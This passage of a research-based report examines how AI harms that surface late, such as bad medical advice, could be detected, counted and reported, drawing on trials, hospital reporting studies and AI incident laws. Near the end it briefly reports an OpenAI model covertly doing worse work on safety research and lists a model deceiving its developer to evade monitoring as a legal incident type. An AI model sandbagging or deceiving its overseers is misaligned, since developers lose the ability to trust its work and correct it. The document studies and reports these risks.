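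The search would find 38 patients whether the rate of harm among chatbot users was 3.8% or about 0.25%. The rate would be 3.8% if 10,000 of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded one in ten of the harmful cases, for a total of 380 cases. It would be about 0.25% if 30,000 used chatbots and staff recorded half of the cases.

Staff can't record AI use that patients don't mention. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*. About 19% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63% of those had told nobody. In a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, 82.5% of people who had used AI before a medical visit answered "No" when asked if they had told a doctor. The survey didn't confirm that they had gone on to see one, so the rate of nondisclosure among those who did could be lower.

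Trends in the notes are hard to interpret too. Mentions of harmful chatbot use rose over the period, but Østergaard told Aarhus University that greater awareness among staff probably explained part of the rise. Asking every patient the same questions would help with both problems. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes a structure for such questions, covering why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their daily lives.

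Even a complete count would not prove that chatbots made anyone ill, because some patients might have got worse anyway. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), says in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom, like the many showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic. He says it could also trigger psychosis or worsen an illness that was already developing.

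A search of medical records can also pick up people who have delusions about AI but have never used a chatbot. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. The researchers classed 28 of them as having "AI psychosis", but another 28 had delusions about AI and no documented chatbot use. Among those classed as having "AI psychosis", 61% were having their first psychotic episode. This could mean that chatbots bring on the illness, or just that first episodes tend to happen at an age when people use chatbots a lot.

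Knowing when heavy chatbot use and symptoms each began would help to separate these explanations. Sarma's team and researchers at Stanford planned to begin comparing patients' chat logs with their treatment records in 2026, according to UCSF. If the heavy use began only after the first symptoms, it can't have caused them, although it may have made them worse.

### Waiting for missed cases to surface

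When a radiologist misses a tumour on a mammogram, the woman gets a normal result and neither of them knows that anything is wrong. A year later she may find a lump. A breast cancer found after a clear screening and before the next one is called an interval cancer. Researchers can randomly assign women to screening with or without AI, wait, and compare the number of interval cancers, without having to work out which mammograms were misread.

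*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared interval cancer rates in two groups, totalling about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot cancers. Interval cancers were 12% less frequent with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

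The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Applying the rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of about 11 among 106,000 women. The trial was designed to test only whether AI screening could be more than 20% worse, and the results indicate that it is not. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%).

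An interval cancer doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). The other 82 tumours either had not started to grow or were impossible for a person to see.

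Because the comparison includes these unavoidable cases, a large improvement or deterioration in reading mammograms can look like a small change in outcomes. If the Swiss proportion held in Sweden, only about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group without AI would have been visible on the mammogram. If AI could prevent only those, the overall fall of 0.21 per 1,000 would mean that it had prevented 38% of them.

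The other drawback is how long such a study takes. The first women entered the trial in April 2021, and the result came out in January 2026. A chatbot company may replace its model several times over a period that long.

Some chatbot errors would become apparent much faster. If a chatbot wrongly tells people with chest pain to stay at home, the worst-affected will be in hospital within days, and researchers could compare admissions among chatbot users with admissions among people who called a nurse. Researchers could use the same method to help settle whether AI has made colonoscopists less skilful, by counting the bowel cancers that appear in the years after a clear examination. The method would not work for harms that never lead to a distinctive event, such as overpaid tax or a friendship that ended for no good reason.

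Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by looking for missed cases. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues used second examinations and laboratory tests, which can reveal an infection that the health worker, the AI and the patient all overlooked. These checks work only for conditions that are already detectable when the patient is examined.

### Watching real patients use a chatbot

Most tests of medical chatbots use invented patients, who can't be harmed. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses, on 100 real patients of a Boston clinic. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days before it.

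A doctor watched each patient's conversation with AMIE live through a shared screen. The doctor had to stop it if the patient seemed likely to harm someone, became very distressed, asked to stop, or was getting advice that could do damage. The doctor also corrected any errors before the patient left the call. The patient then went to their appointment with a different clinician, who received the transcript. Eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and decided what the problem had been.

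The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They spoke up three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The later review of the records found that AMIE's list had not included the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases the researchers could analyse. The supervisors could hardly have known this at the time, since some of those diagnoses depended on tests that nobody had done yet.

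A missing diagnosis is not in itself an injury, and all 98 patients saw a clinician soon afterwards. This design finds errors safely, but it also prevents much of the harm that researchers might want to measure. It can't show what happens to a person who reads the same list alone and decides not to see a doctor. Brodeur and colleagues did check the records of the two patients who missed their appointments, and neither had been harmed as a result.

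The records are also an imperfect check. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which was often just the clinician's best judgment. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions first. If AMIE led a clinician to the wrong diagnosis and the patient recovered anyway, the review would have counted AMIE as correct.

Seeing no stops in 100 conversations doesn't prove that dangerous conversations are very rare. Even if 3% of conversations needed to be stopped, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, and the patients knew that a doctor was watching. Google, which makes AMIE, paid for the study. A trial large enough to find rare dangers would be very expensive, because every conversation takes a doctor's time.

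### Re-reading old conversations and asking what happened next

Companies already store large numbers of conversations, some of which contain errors that no system could detect when they took place. A model released a year later may be able to. A follow-up study could use this in the following way:

1. Ask users for permission to keep their conversations and to contact them later.
2. After a year, have a stronger model read the conversations and mark the answers that could have hurt someone.
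3. Have experts check the marked answers.
4. Contact the users who received them, along with similar users who received good answers, and ask what they did.
5. With their permission, compare what they say with medical or other records.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a dangerous error. The stronger model finds 80% of these, or 800, and wrongly marks 1% of the other 99,000, or 990. More than half of the marked answers are fine, so the experts are necessary. If half of the 800 users reply and three-quarters of those followed the advice, about 300 people acted on a dangerous answer. If the advice injured 5% of them, the study would find 15 injuries. Researchers who interviewed 400 randomly chosen users would expect to find none.

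No published study seems to have done all of this, but researchers have done each part separately. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a system in which AI models sort a million Claude conversations into topics so that no employee has to read them. Sharma and colleagues also used AI models to read for signs of distorted judgment. Luettgau and colleagues followed up with people two to three weeks after they received advice from GPT-4o, asking what they had done with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues invited participants back up to 10 months later.

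Clio protects users by removing private details and reporting only on groups of conversations, so its results don't identify anyone to contact. A follow-up study would need its own group of users who had agreed to more intrusive research.

People who donate their chat histories may be unusual. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories and answered a survey. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in a large public collection. The longer conversations are much better for studying how people use a chatbot over time, but the people who have them may not be typical. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated their chats were more likely to be single and had told the chatbot more about themselves than those who refused. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate.

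The stronger model would also need each person's whole history, in order. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes without a single reply that looks unsafe.

People who learn in an interview that a chatbot's answer was wrong may start to blame it for everything that followed, so the interviewer should ask what they did about the rash before mentioning the mistake. The comparison with users who got good answers is also unfair, because chatbots probably make more mistakes on difficult problems, which turn out badly more often whatever the advice.

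Researchers who find that somebody is still taking the wrong dose have to warn that person, which cuts short the harm the researchers are trying to measure. Being able to warn people would be a good reason to run the study even if it produced no statistics.

### Assigning AI at random

Randomly assigning who gets AI gives the best evidence of its effects, because the two groups are otherwise alike on average. Researchers can then take the outcomes from hospital, court or tax records, so participants don't have to remember using AI or suspect that it harmed them.

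Researchers can randomise whole groups instead of individuals. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), some science and engineering courses got AI tools and others didn't. Every student on a course had the same access, including those who refused to share their data. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than individual patients, because a clinician who used the AI for some patients could hardly avoid applying what they learned from it to others.

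In the Kenyan records, clinicians with the AI were somewhat less likely to identify patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes (the odds were 0.88 times as high). The researchers compared many outcomes, so this difference may well be due to chance. If the difference is real, the affected patients would not have known that their risk had been missed, and nobody at the clinics would have seen a mistake in any single visit.

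For chatbots that anyone can open on a phone, researchers can't create a group without access. They can instead encourage a random half of the participants to use one, for example with a free subscription, and then compare everyone in the two halves, whether or not they took up the offer. The effect of using the chatbot is roughly:

effect of use = difference in injury rate between the halves / difference in the share who use it

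If encouraging people to use a chatbot raises use from 30% to 50%, and injuries rise by 0.04 per 1,000 people, the effect of use is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2 extra injuries per 1,000 users. This applies only to people who used a chatbot because they were encouraged to, and they may differ from those who would have used one anyway. It also assumes that encouragement affects injuries only by changing who uses the chatbot.

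### How many people a trial would need

Serious injuries are rare, so a trial needs a great many participants to detect a change in them. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with AI. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Suppose AI raises the injury rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000:

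n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001199) / 0.0002² ≈ 430,000

The trial would need about 860,000 people in all. It would expect 430 injuries in one group and 516 in the other. Small changes in the assumptions make a big difference:

| Injuries per 1,000 people without AI | With AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 430,000 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 78,000 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 23,500 |
| 10 | 12 | 43,000 |
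| 1.0, with encouragement raising use from 30% to 50% | 1.2 | 10.6 million |

The number of people in the last row is so large because encouragement changes the behaviour of only a fifth of them. The injury rates in the two halves would be 1.06 and 1.10 per 1,000, and detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people.

Existing trials are much smaller than this. By the same formula, the Swedish trial would have needed nearly 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference it found. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend the trial, although the AI itself cost only four cents per patient.

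A university department can't recruit 860,000 people, and a regional health service would struggle to. The Danish region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so more than 60% would have to take part. A national health service or a very large insurer could recruit enough people and would already hold their medical records. A leading AI company could also recruit enough people. According to *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* in Becker's Hospital Review, OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week. The trial would need fewer than 0.3% of them.

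A company could also avoid the problem of encouragement by comparing two versions of its chatbot, such as the current one and one that asks more questions before it answers. Everyone in the trial would use the chatbot. The trial would measure how much harm the company could prevent, but not whether the chatbot is safer than a search engine or a doctor.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Harm it can reveal | Harm it misses | Evidence of cause | Example |
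|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching health records | Cases that staff described but nobody reported | Use that patients hid or staff left out | Weak, with no comparison group | Olsen and colleagues |
| Waiting for missed cases | Errors that lead to a recognisable illness later | Harm with no distinctive later event | Strong if the groups are random | Gommers and colleagues |
| Supervised use | Errors that a doctor or later records can expose | Rare dangers, and what happens when nobody is watching | Weak without a comparison group | Brodeur and colleagues |
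| Re-reading and contacting users | Wrong answers and what people did with them | Errors the newer model also makes, and users who refuse or can't be found | Moderate, since users with wrong answers may have harder problems | Only parts so far, such as Tamkin and colleagues |
| Random access or encouragement | A difference in injuries, even if nobody can say which ones AI caused | Rare harm, unless the trial is huge | Strong | Agweyu and colleagues |

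The designs work better together. Researchers can use records or old conversations to work out which injuries to look for, then run a trial that concentrates on people at high risk of those injuries, which needs far fewer participants. For software, the equivalent of waiting for missed cases is tracing published flaws back to the AI tools that introduced them. It has the same weakness, because it leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

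### Consent, lost records and people who disappear

Asking for consent is often hardest in the studies that cover the most people. Olsen and colleagues could include every patient because the region's legal office waived the consent requirement. Such a waiver is easier to defend for a search of existing notes than for an experiment that might make people worse. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) argues that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and take part only if they choose to. This seems right, but people who opt in may be more confident or more careful than the rest, and may be injured less often.

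Removing names doesn't make a long chat history anonymous. A person who mentions their town, their job and their sister's illness over six months may be easy to recognise. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) used histories that volunteers donated, and warns that these histories may still identify people after researchers remove the obvious details. Summary figures can also be sensitive, so Olsen and colleagues could not give exact numbers for any type of harm that affected fewer than five patients.

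Privacy rules also limit how far outsiders can check a study. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts because the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share the rest. The institute says the transcripts often contain personal data and that someone could use them to train more persuasive AI.

Deleting data protects people, but it can destroy the only evidence of where a harm came from. *Bowling with ChatGPT* commits to deleting its data within three years of the project's end. That is long enough to follow up a wrong dose, but not a faulty will, which may go unnoticed until the person dies. Researchers could delete the conversation but keep a short coded entry with the date, the subject and the type of error.

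Dropout can distort results even in a large study. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 of 1,000 users. If half of the harmed users and 80% of the others answer a later survey, 50 of the 770 replies will come from harmed users, and the survey will show a harm rate of 6.5% instead of 10%. *Living with AI Companions*, which lost nearly two-thirds of its participants in about a year, used a statistical correction for this, but such corrections rest on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

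Losing track of even a few patients matters when the outcome is rare. The Kenyan trial lost only 90 of its 9,691 patients to follow-up, but 61 were in the AI group and 29 in the other. Each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so if many of the missing patients had done badly, the result would look different. Taking outcomes from national records would avoid most of this problem, if the records cover everywhere people go for treatment.

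AI companies control much of the evidence, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing it even when doing so would be in the public interest. Companies also lack information that researchers need. OpenAI's researchers noted in 2025 that ChatGPT didn't collect basic facts such as users' gender, and that few users fill in surveys.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that in July 2026, OpenAI gave more people access to a feature that links their medical records and data from wearable devices to ChatGPT. For users who turn it on, the company could hold both ChatGPT's advice and the later diagnosis. It could then run some follow-up studies without a health service, but it would be investigating its own product with data that nobody else could check.

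## How harms found later could enter failure counts

A follow-up study may discover that a chatbot injured someone two years earlier, but most failure counts have no way to include the injury. Suppose a chatbot tells a man in March 2026 that he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, a combination that raises the risk of internal bleeding. He takes both for months, and in January 2027 he goes into hospital with a bleeding ulcer. In 2028, a researcher comparing chat logs with hospital records links the ulcer to the chatbot's advice. By then, anyone who counts AI failures by year has already published the figures for 2026.

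### What a count needs

The ulcer can enter a count only if the people who run it have settled five things:

1. A definition of a case. It has to say whether one night in hospital is serious enough, and whether an answer that is safe for most people counts as a failure when it harms someone who takes a blood thinner.
2. A kept record of the interaction. If the company deleted the chat after a month, nobody can check in 2028 what the chatbot wrote or which version wrote it.
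3. A standard of attribution. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers by itself, and the man might have taken it without asking anyone. The standard says how likely it must be that the answer made the difference.
4. Someone with a duty to report. Otherwise the researcher, the hospital and the company may each leave it to the others.
5. A rule for revising earlier periods. The error happened in 2026, the injury in 2027 and the discovery in 2028.

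The year in which a harm should be counted depends on the purpose of the count. A count meant to show whether AI systems are getting safer should use the year of the error. The AI Incident Database instead used the date of the case report for the bromide poisoning. Recording all three dates would let people count either way.

Counting by the year of the error makes recent years look too good, because their harms have had less time to surface. In this invented example, the count is revised at the end of each year:

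| Year of the error | Harms known by the end of 2025 | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 2026 | – | 26 | 65 |
| 2027 | – | – | 30 |

The number of harms found by the end of the year in which they occurred rose each year, from 20 to 26 to 30, even though the last column appears to show that harm more than halved in 2027. If the harms from 2027 surface at the same pace as those from 2025, the count for 2027 will reach 90 by the end of 2029. That forecast would be too high if doctors began asking every patient about chatbots in 2027, because more of that year's harms would then have surfaced early.

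### What hospitals learned about definitions and duties

Hospitals have faced the same problem for decades. Inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified the harm suffered in hospital by a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. They then asked the hospitals for their incident reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, their 2012 report, estimates that the reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm.

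Every hospital had such a reporting system, and administrators relied heavily on it. But staff did not consider 61% of the harmful events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but did not report this time. So more events were missed because of what counted as a case than because staff forgot or were reluctant to report them.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, again attributes missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Of 266 events, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspectors could not tell for the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. The later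 review also counted surveillance systems other than incident reports, so its 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%. Most of the captured events were found through reviews of medical records or live monitoring of patients.

A legal duty to report doesn't ensure that harms are reported. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 patient harm events they had captured, but the hospitals reported only five to the authorities. That sample is small, but nursing homes also failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay, according to a 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page.

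Doctors report even less of the harm from medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% had not. The figure was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

Under-reporting rates in the middle half of these studies ranged from 82% to 98%. One report could therefore represent anywhere from about 6 to 50 reactions, and nobody could work out the true number from the reports alone. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that an earlier review had strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and think about reporting. Chatbot users have no training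 in reporting and often don't know there is anywhere to report harm, so they will probably report an even smaller share of it.

### Searching records with a trigger list

Hospitals find far more harm when someone looks for it. Having a doctor or nurse read each patient's whole record is thorough but takes too long for routine use. Reviewers can work faster with a trigger list, which is a list of clues to possible harm, such as an abnormal blood test, an order to stop a medicine, or a dose of an antidote. For example, a patient who received the antidote to a blood thinner may have been given too much of the blood thinner.

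*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) tested the method on 795 records from three large American hospitals. Trained reviewers scanned each record for triggers. When they found one, they read further to decide whether the patient's care had caused harm and how serious the harm was. A doctor then made the final decision.

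The trigger list found 354 harmful events. An automated search of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4. The "ten times" in the title therefore refers to the trigger list and the codes. Although these hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, the trigger list found nearly 90 times as many events as voluntary reports did.

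To see what the triggers missed, a separate team studied all the available information on the patients at one of the hospitals. The trigger list had identified 94.9% of the patients who had been harmed, and voluntary reports had identified none. The 354 events are not all mistakes, because Classen and colleagues counted any physical injury that medical care had contributed to, whether or not it was preventable.

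There seems to be no published trigger list for AI harm. A first version might include these:

| Where to look | Trigger | What a reviewer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | A user comes back with a new symptom or a letter from a court | Whether the chatbot's earlier advice contributed |
| Old answers | A newer model disagrees about a dose, a deadline or a tax limit | Which answer was right, and what the user did |
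| Medical notes | A mention of a chatbot close to an abnormal test or an abandoned treatment | What the chatbot wrote, and when |
| Code | An urgent security fix to lines that an AI tool signed | Whether the tool introduced the flaw, and whether anyone exploited it |
| Documents | Someone restores an old version weeks after an AI edit | Who relied on the faulty version in the meantime |

Most triggers would be harmless. People restore old versions of documents for many reasons, and the newer model may be the one that is wrong.

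Trigger lists would work less well for AI than for hospitals, because a hospital record usually contains both the treatment and what happened next. The man's ulcer might be recorded only in his medical notes and his use of the chatbot only in the chat log, so reviewers would need to see both to connect them.

AI injuries are also probably much rarer. The inspectors' 2018 sample contained 299 harmful events among 770 patients. If a chatbot injured one user in 1,000, a random sample of 770 users would contain fewer than one injury on average. Reviewers would therefore have to concentrate on risky subjects and on conversations with triggers. They should still read some conversations without triggers to estimate how many injuries the trigger list misses.

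A trigger also has to be an event. Someone whose judgment has slowly worsened may never do anything that would set one off.

### Harm that nobody can assign to a person

Sometimes a study can show that AI has injured people without showing which people. Suppose a large trial finds that injuries rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000 people when they use a chatbot. The attributable fraction is the share of injuries among chatbot users that would not have occurred without the chatbot:

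attributable fraction = (1.2 − 1.0) / 1.2 = 1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 chatbot users, 12 are injured. Ten would have been injured anyway, and they may be indistinguishable from the two whose injuries were due to the chatbot. If a count includes only cases that are more likely than not due to AI, a reviewer who knows nothing else about the 12 will record zero, because each case has only a one-in-six chance of being due to AI. A reviewer who accepts every injury to a chatbot user will record 12, six times the true number.

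An average case passes the "more likely than not" test only if the chatbot more than doubles the injury rate. From a baseline of 1 injury per 1,000, a rise to 1.5 gives an attributable fraction of 33%, and a rise to 2.0 gives exactly 50%, so the test would count none of the extra injuries at either rate.

Evidence about a particular person can change the odds. If the log shows that the chatbot told the man to combine the two medicines, and he had never taken ibuprofen before, his case is much stronger than average. The test therefore favours harm that follows a clear written instruction and will tend to miss harm from something the chatbot left out.

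The 17% figure is also correct only if the chatbot prevents no injuries. If it prevents 0.3 injuries per 1,000 people and causes 0.5, the rate still rises from 1.0 to 1.2, but the chatbot caused 42% of the injuries among its users (0.5 / 1.2). A trial measures only the net change, so its results would be the same in both cases.

Harm of this kind can enter a count only as an estimated excess with a range. In a trial with 430,000 people in each group, the size calculated earlier, the chatbot group would have 86 more injuries on average, and chance alone could plausibly put the difference anywhere from 26 to 146. For 10 million users, that comes to about 2,000 extra injuries, with a range of 600 to 3,400. The count might then look like this:

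| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed cases, each with a record and a reviewer's decision | 40 |
| Estimated excess injuries | 2,000 (600 to 3,400) |

Adding the two lines would be a mistake, because the 40 confirmed cases may already be part of the 2,000. It would also make trends meaningless, as happened when Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm totals mixed individual cases with population estimates.

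The second line, the estimated excess, can also be negative. This would happen if a chatbot prevented more injuries than it caused, even if it had 40 confirmed victims.

### Which unseen harms the law would capture

Four recent laws require AI companies to report some kinds of harm:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 15 days after the company becomes aware, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
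| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one has occurred | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one has occurred | January 2027 |

All of these deadlines start when the company finds out, not when the error occurs. A company that learns in 2030 about an injury from 2028 would still have to report it, if the injury met the definition. But the deadline never starts if nobody connects the injury to the AI system.

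The EU has by far the broadest definition. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a hospital stay as serious harm to health. Its examples of indirect causation include several unseen harms. In one, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor then misses a condition they would otherwise have easily identified.

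Article 73 would miss many of these cases. If an AI system is a medical device, as many systems that read scans are, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's separate rules for devices cover reports of injuries. "High-risk" systems are mostly those for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or safety parts of regulated products, so a general chatbot that answers a question about ibuprofen probably doesn't qualify. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which might cover the ulcer.

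The draft also excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. If the man with bromide poisoning asked a chemistry question and applied the answer to his food, a company could argue that the mistake was his.

An AI system's failure counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. An injury with a 17% chance of being due to AI would fail this test. Under this wording, a company could run the trial described above, learn that its chatbot was injuring about 2,000 people, and have no individual case to report.

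Discrimination is an exception. The draft says that companies should report large-scale breaches of fundamental rights, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Hiring statistics can reveal such exclusion even if no rejected candidate suspects it, and nobody has to work out which of them would have got the job.

The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The rules for listed uses will mostly not apply to systems already on the market by 2 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies those systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. The duty to report is in Article 73, which is in a different chapter,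 but it will probably have little effect until the new dates because one of the delayed sections defines a high-risk system.

The three American laws are much narrower. They apply to companies that train the largest AI models, and they define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four types:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
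- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Two thousand injuries from bad medical advice in 2,000 separate conversations would meet none of these conditions. A security hole in AI-written code would also meet none of them, even if criminals later used it to steal a million customers' records.

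Of the four types, only deception by a model is hidden by definition, and it is hidden from the developer. The OpenAI model that covertly did worse work on safety research might have counted, but only if its behavior undermined the company's controls and materially increased catastrophic risk.

The governor signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it aligns some key definitions with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer follows the law and its own safety plan, but they won't look for injured users.

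All three states let a company amend its report when it learns more, but none requires it to. New York will publish yearly summaries from 2028. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), each summary will cover the incidents that officials have reviewed since the last one. An error from 2027 that is discovered in 2030 could therefore appear in the summary for 2031, without any correction to the earlier figures.

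These laws are meant to warn governments about disasters, and they may do that well. But if New York's first summary contains no incidents, that will be no evidence about whether chatbots give dangerous advice.

### Objections to counting harm found later

Counting this way costs money that companies could spend on making their products safer. Hospitals often do little after they find harm. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, and had made improvements after 11. But a sample is much cheaper than a full count and still shows which kinds of harm are most common. A regulator could also limit the duty to count to the largest companies and to subjects such as medicine and law, where a wrong answer is most likely to injure someone.

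Privacy is harder to reconcile with late discovery, because counting harms found later requires old conversations, and privacy rules often favour deleting them. A company could keep full records only for a random sample of users who agree to it, and delete everyone else's as usual. It would miss most individual cases but could still estimate how many there were. Secrecy can also protect companies too much. All three states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public records laws, so outsiders won't be able to check how officials reached their totals.

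Reviewers will also blame AI for harm it didn't cause. Suppose 10,000 chatbot users go into hospital, and the chatbot caused 20 of the admissions. If reviewers correctly identify 16 of these and wrongly blame the chatbot for just 1% of the others, they will add about 100 false cases, and 86% of the cases they attribute to the chatbot will be wrong. Researchers can measure this error by giving reviewers some cases in which the conversation took place after the illness had begun, with the dates removed. The chatbot can't have caused those illnesses, so the share that reviewers blame on it shows how often they make this mistake.

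The most serious objection to counting harms found later is that it can make the companies that search hardest for them look less safe. If one company's products harm 500 people and it finds 40% of them, it will report 200 cases. A competitor that harms 1,000 people and finds 5% of them will report 50. The competitor will look four times as safe, although it harms twice as many people. AI coding tools that sign their work already look worse than others for a similar reason.

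The Illinois law partly deals with this by fining companies for failing to report incidents, not for having them. The maximum fine starts at $1 million for a first violation. But customers, journalists and courts will still see the higher incident count, and a company's lawyers may advise it not to look for more incidents.

A better solution is for someone outside the companies to look for harms, using the same method for every company. The hospital inspectors did this by drawing their own samples of patients, and found that 27% had suffered harm in October 2008 and about a quarter in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Over the same period, the share of harm that hospitals captured rose from 14% to at least 35%, though the two reviews did not count quite the same systems. Anyone relying on the hospitals' own records would have concluded that harm had more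 than doubled.
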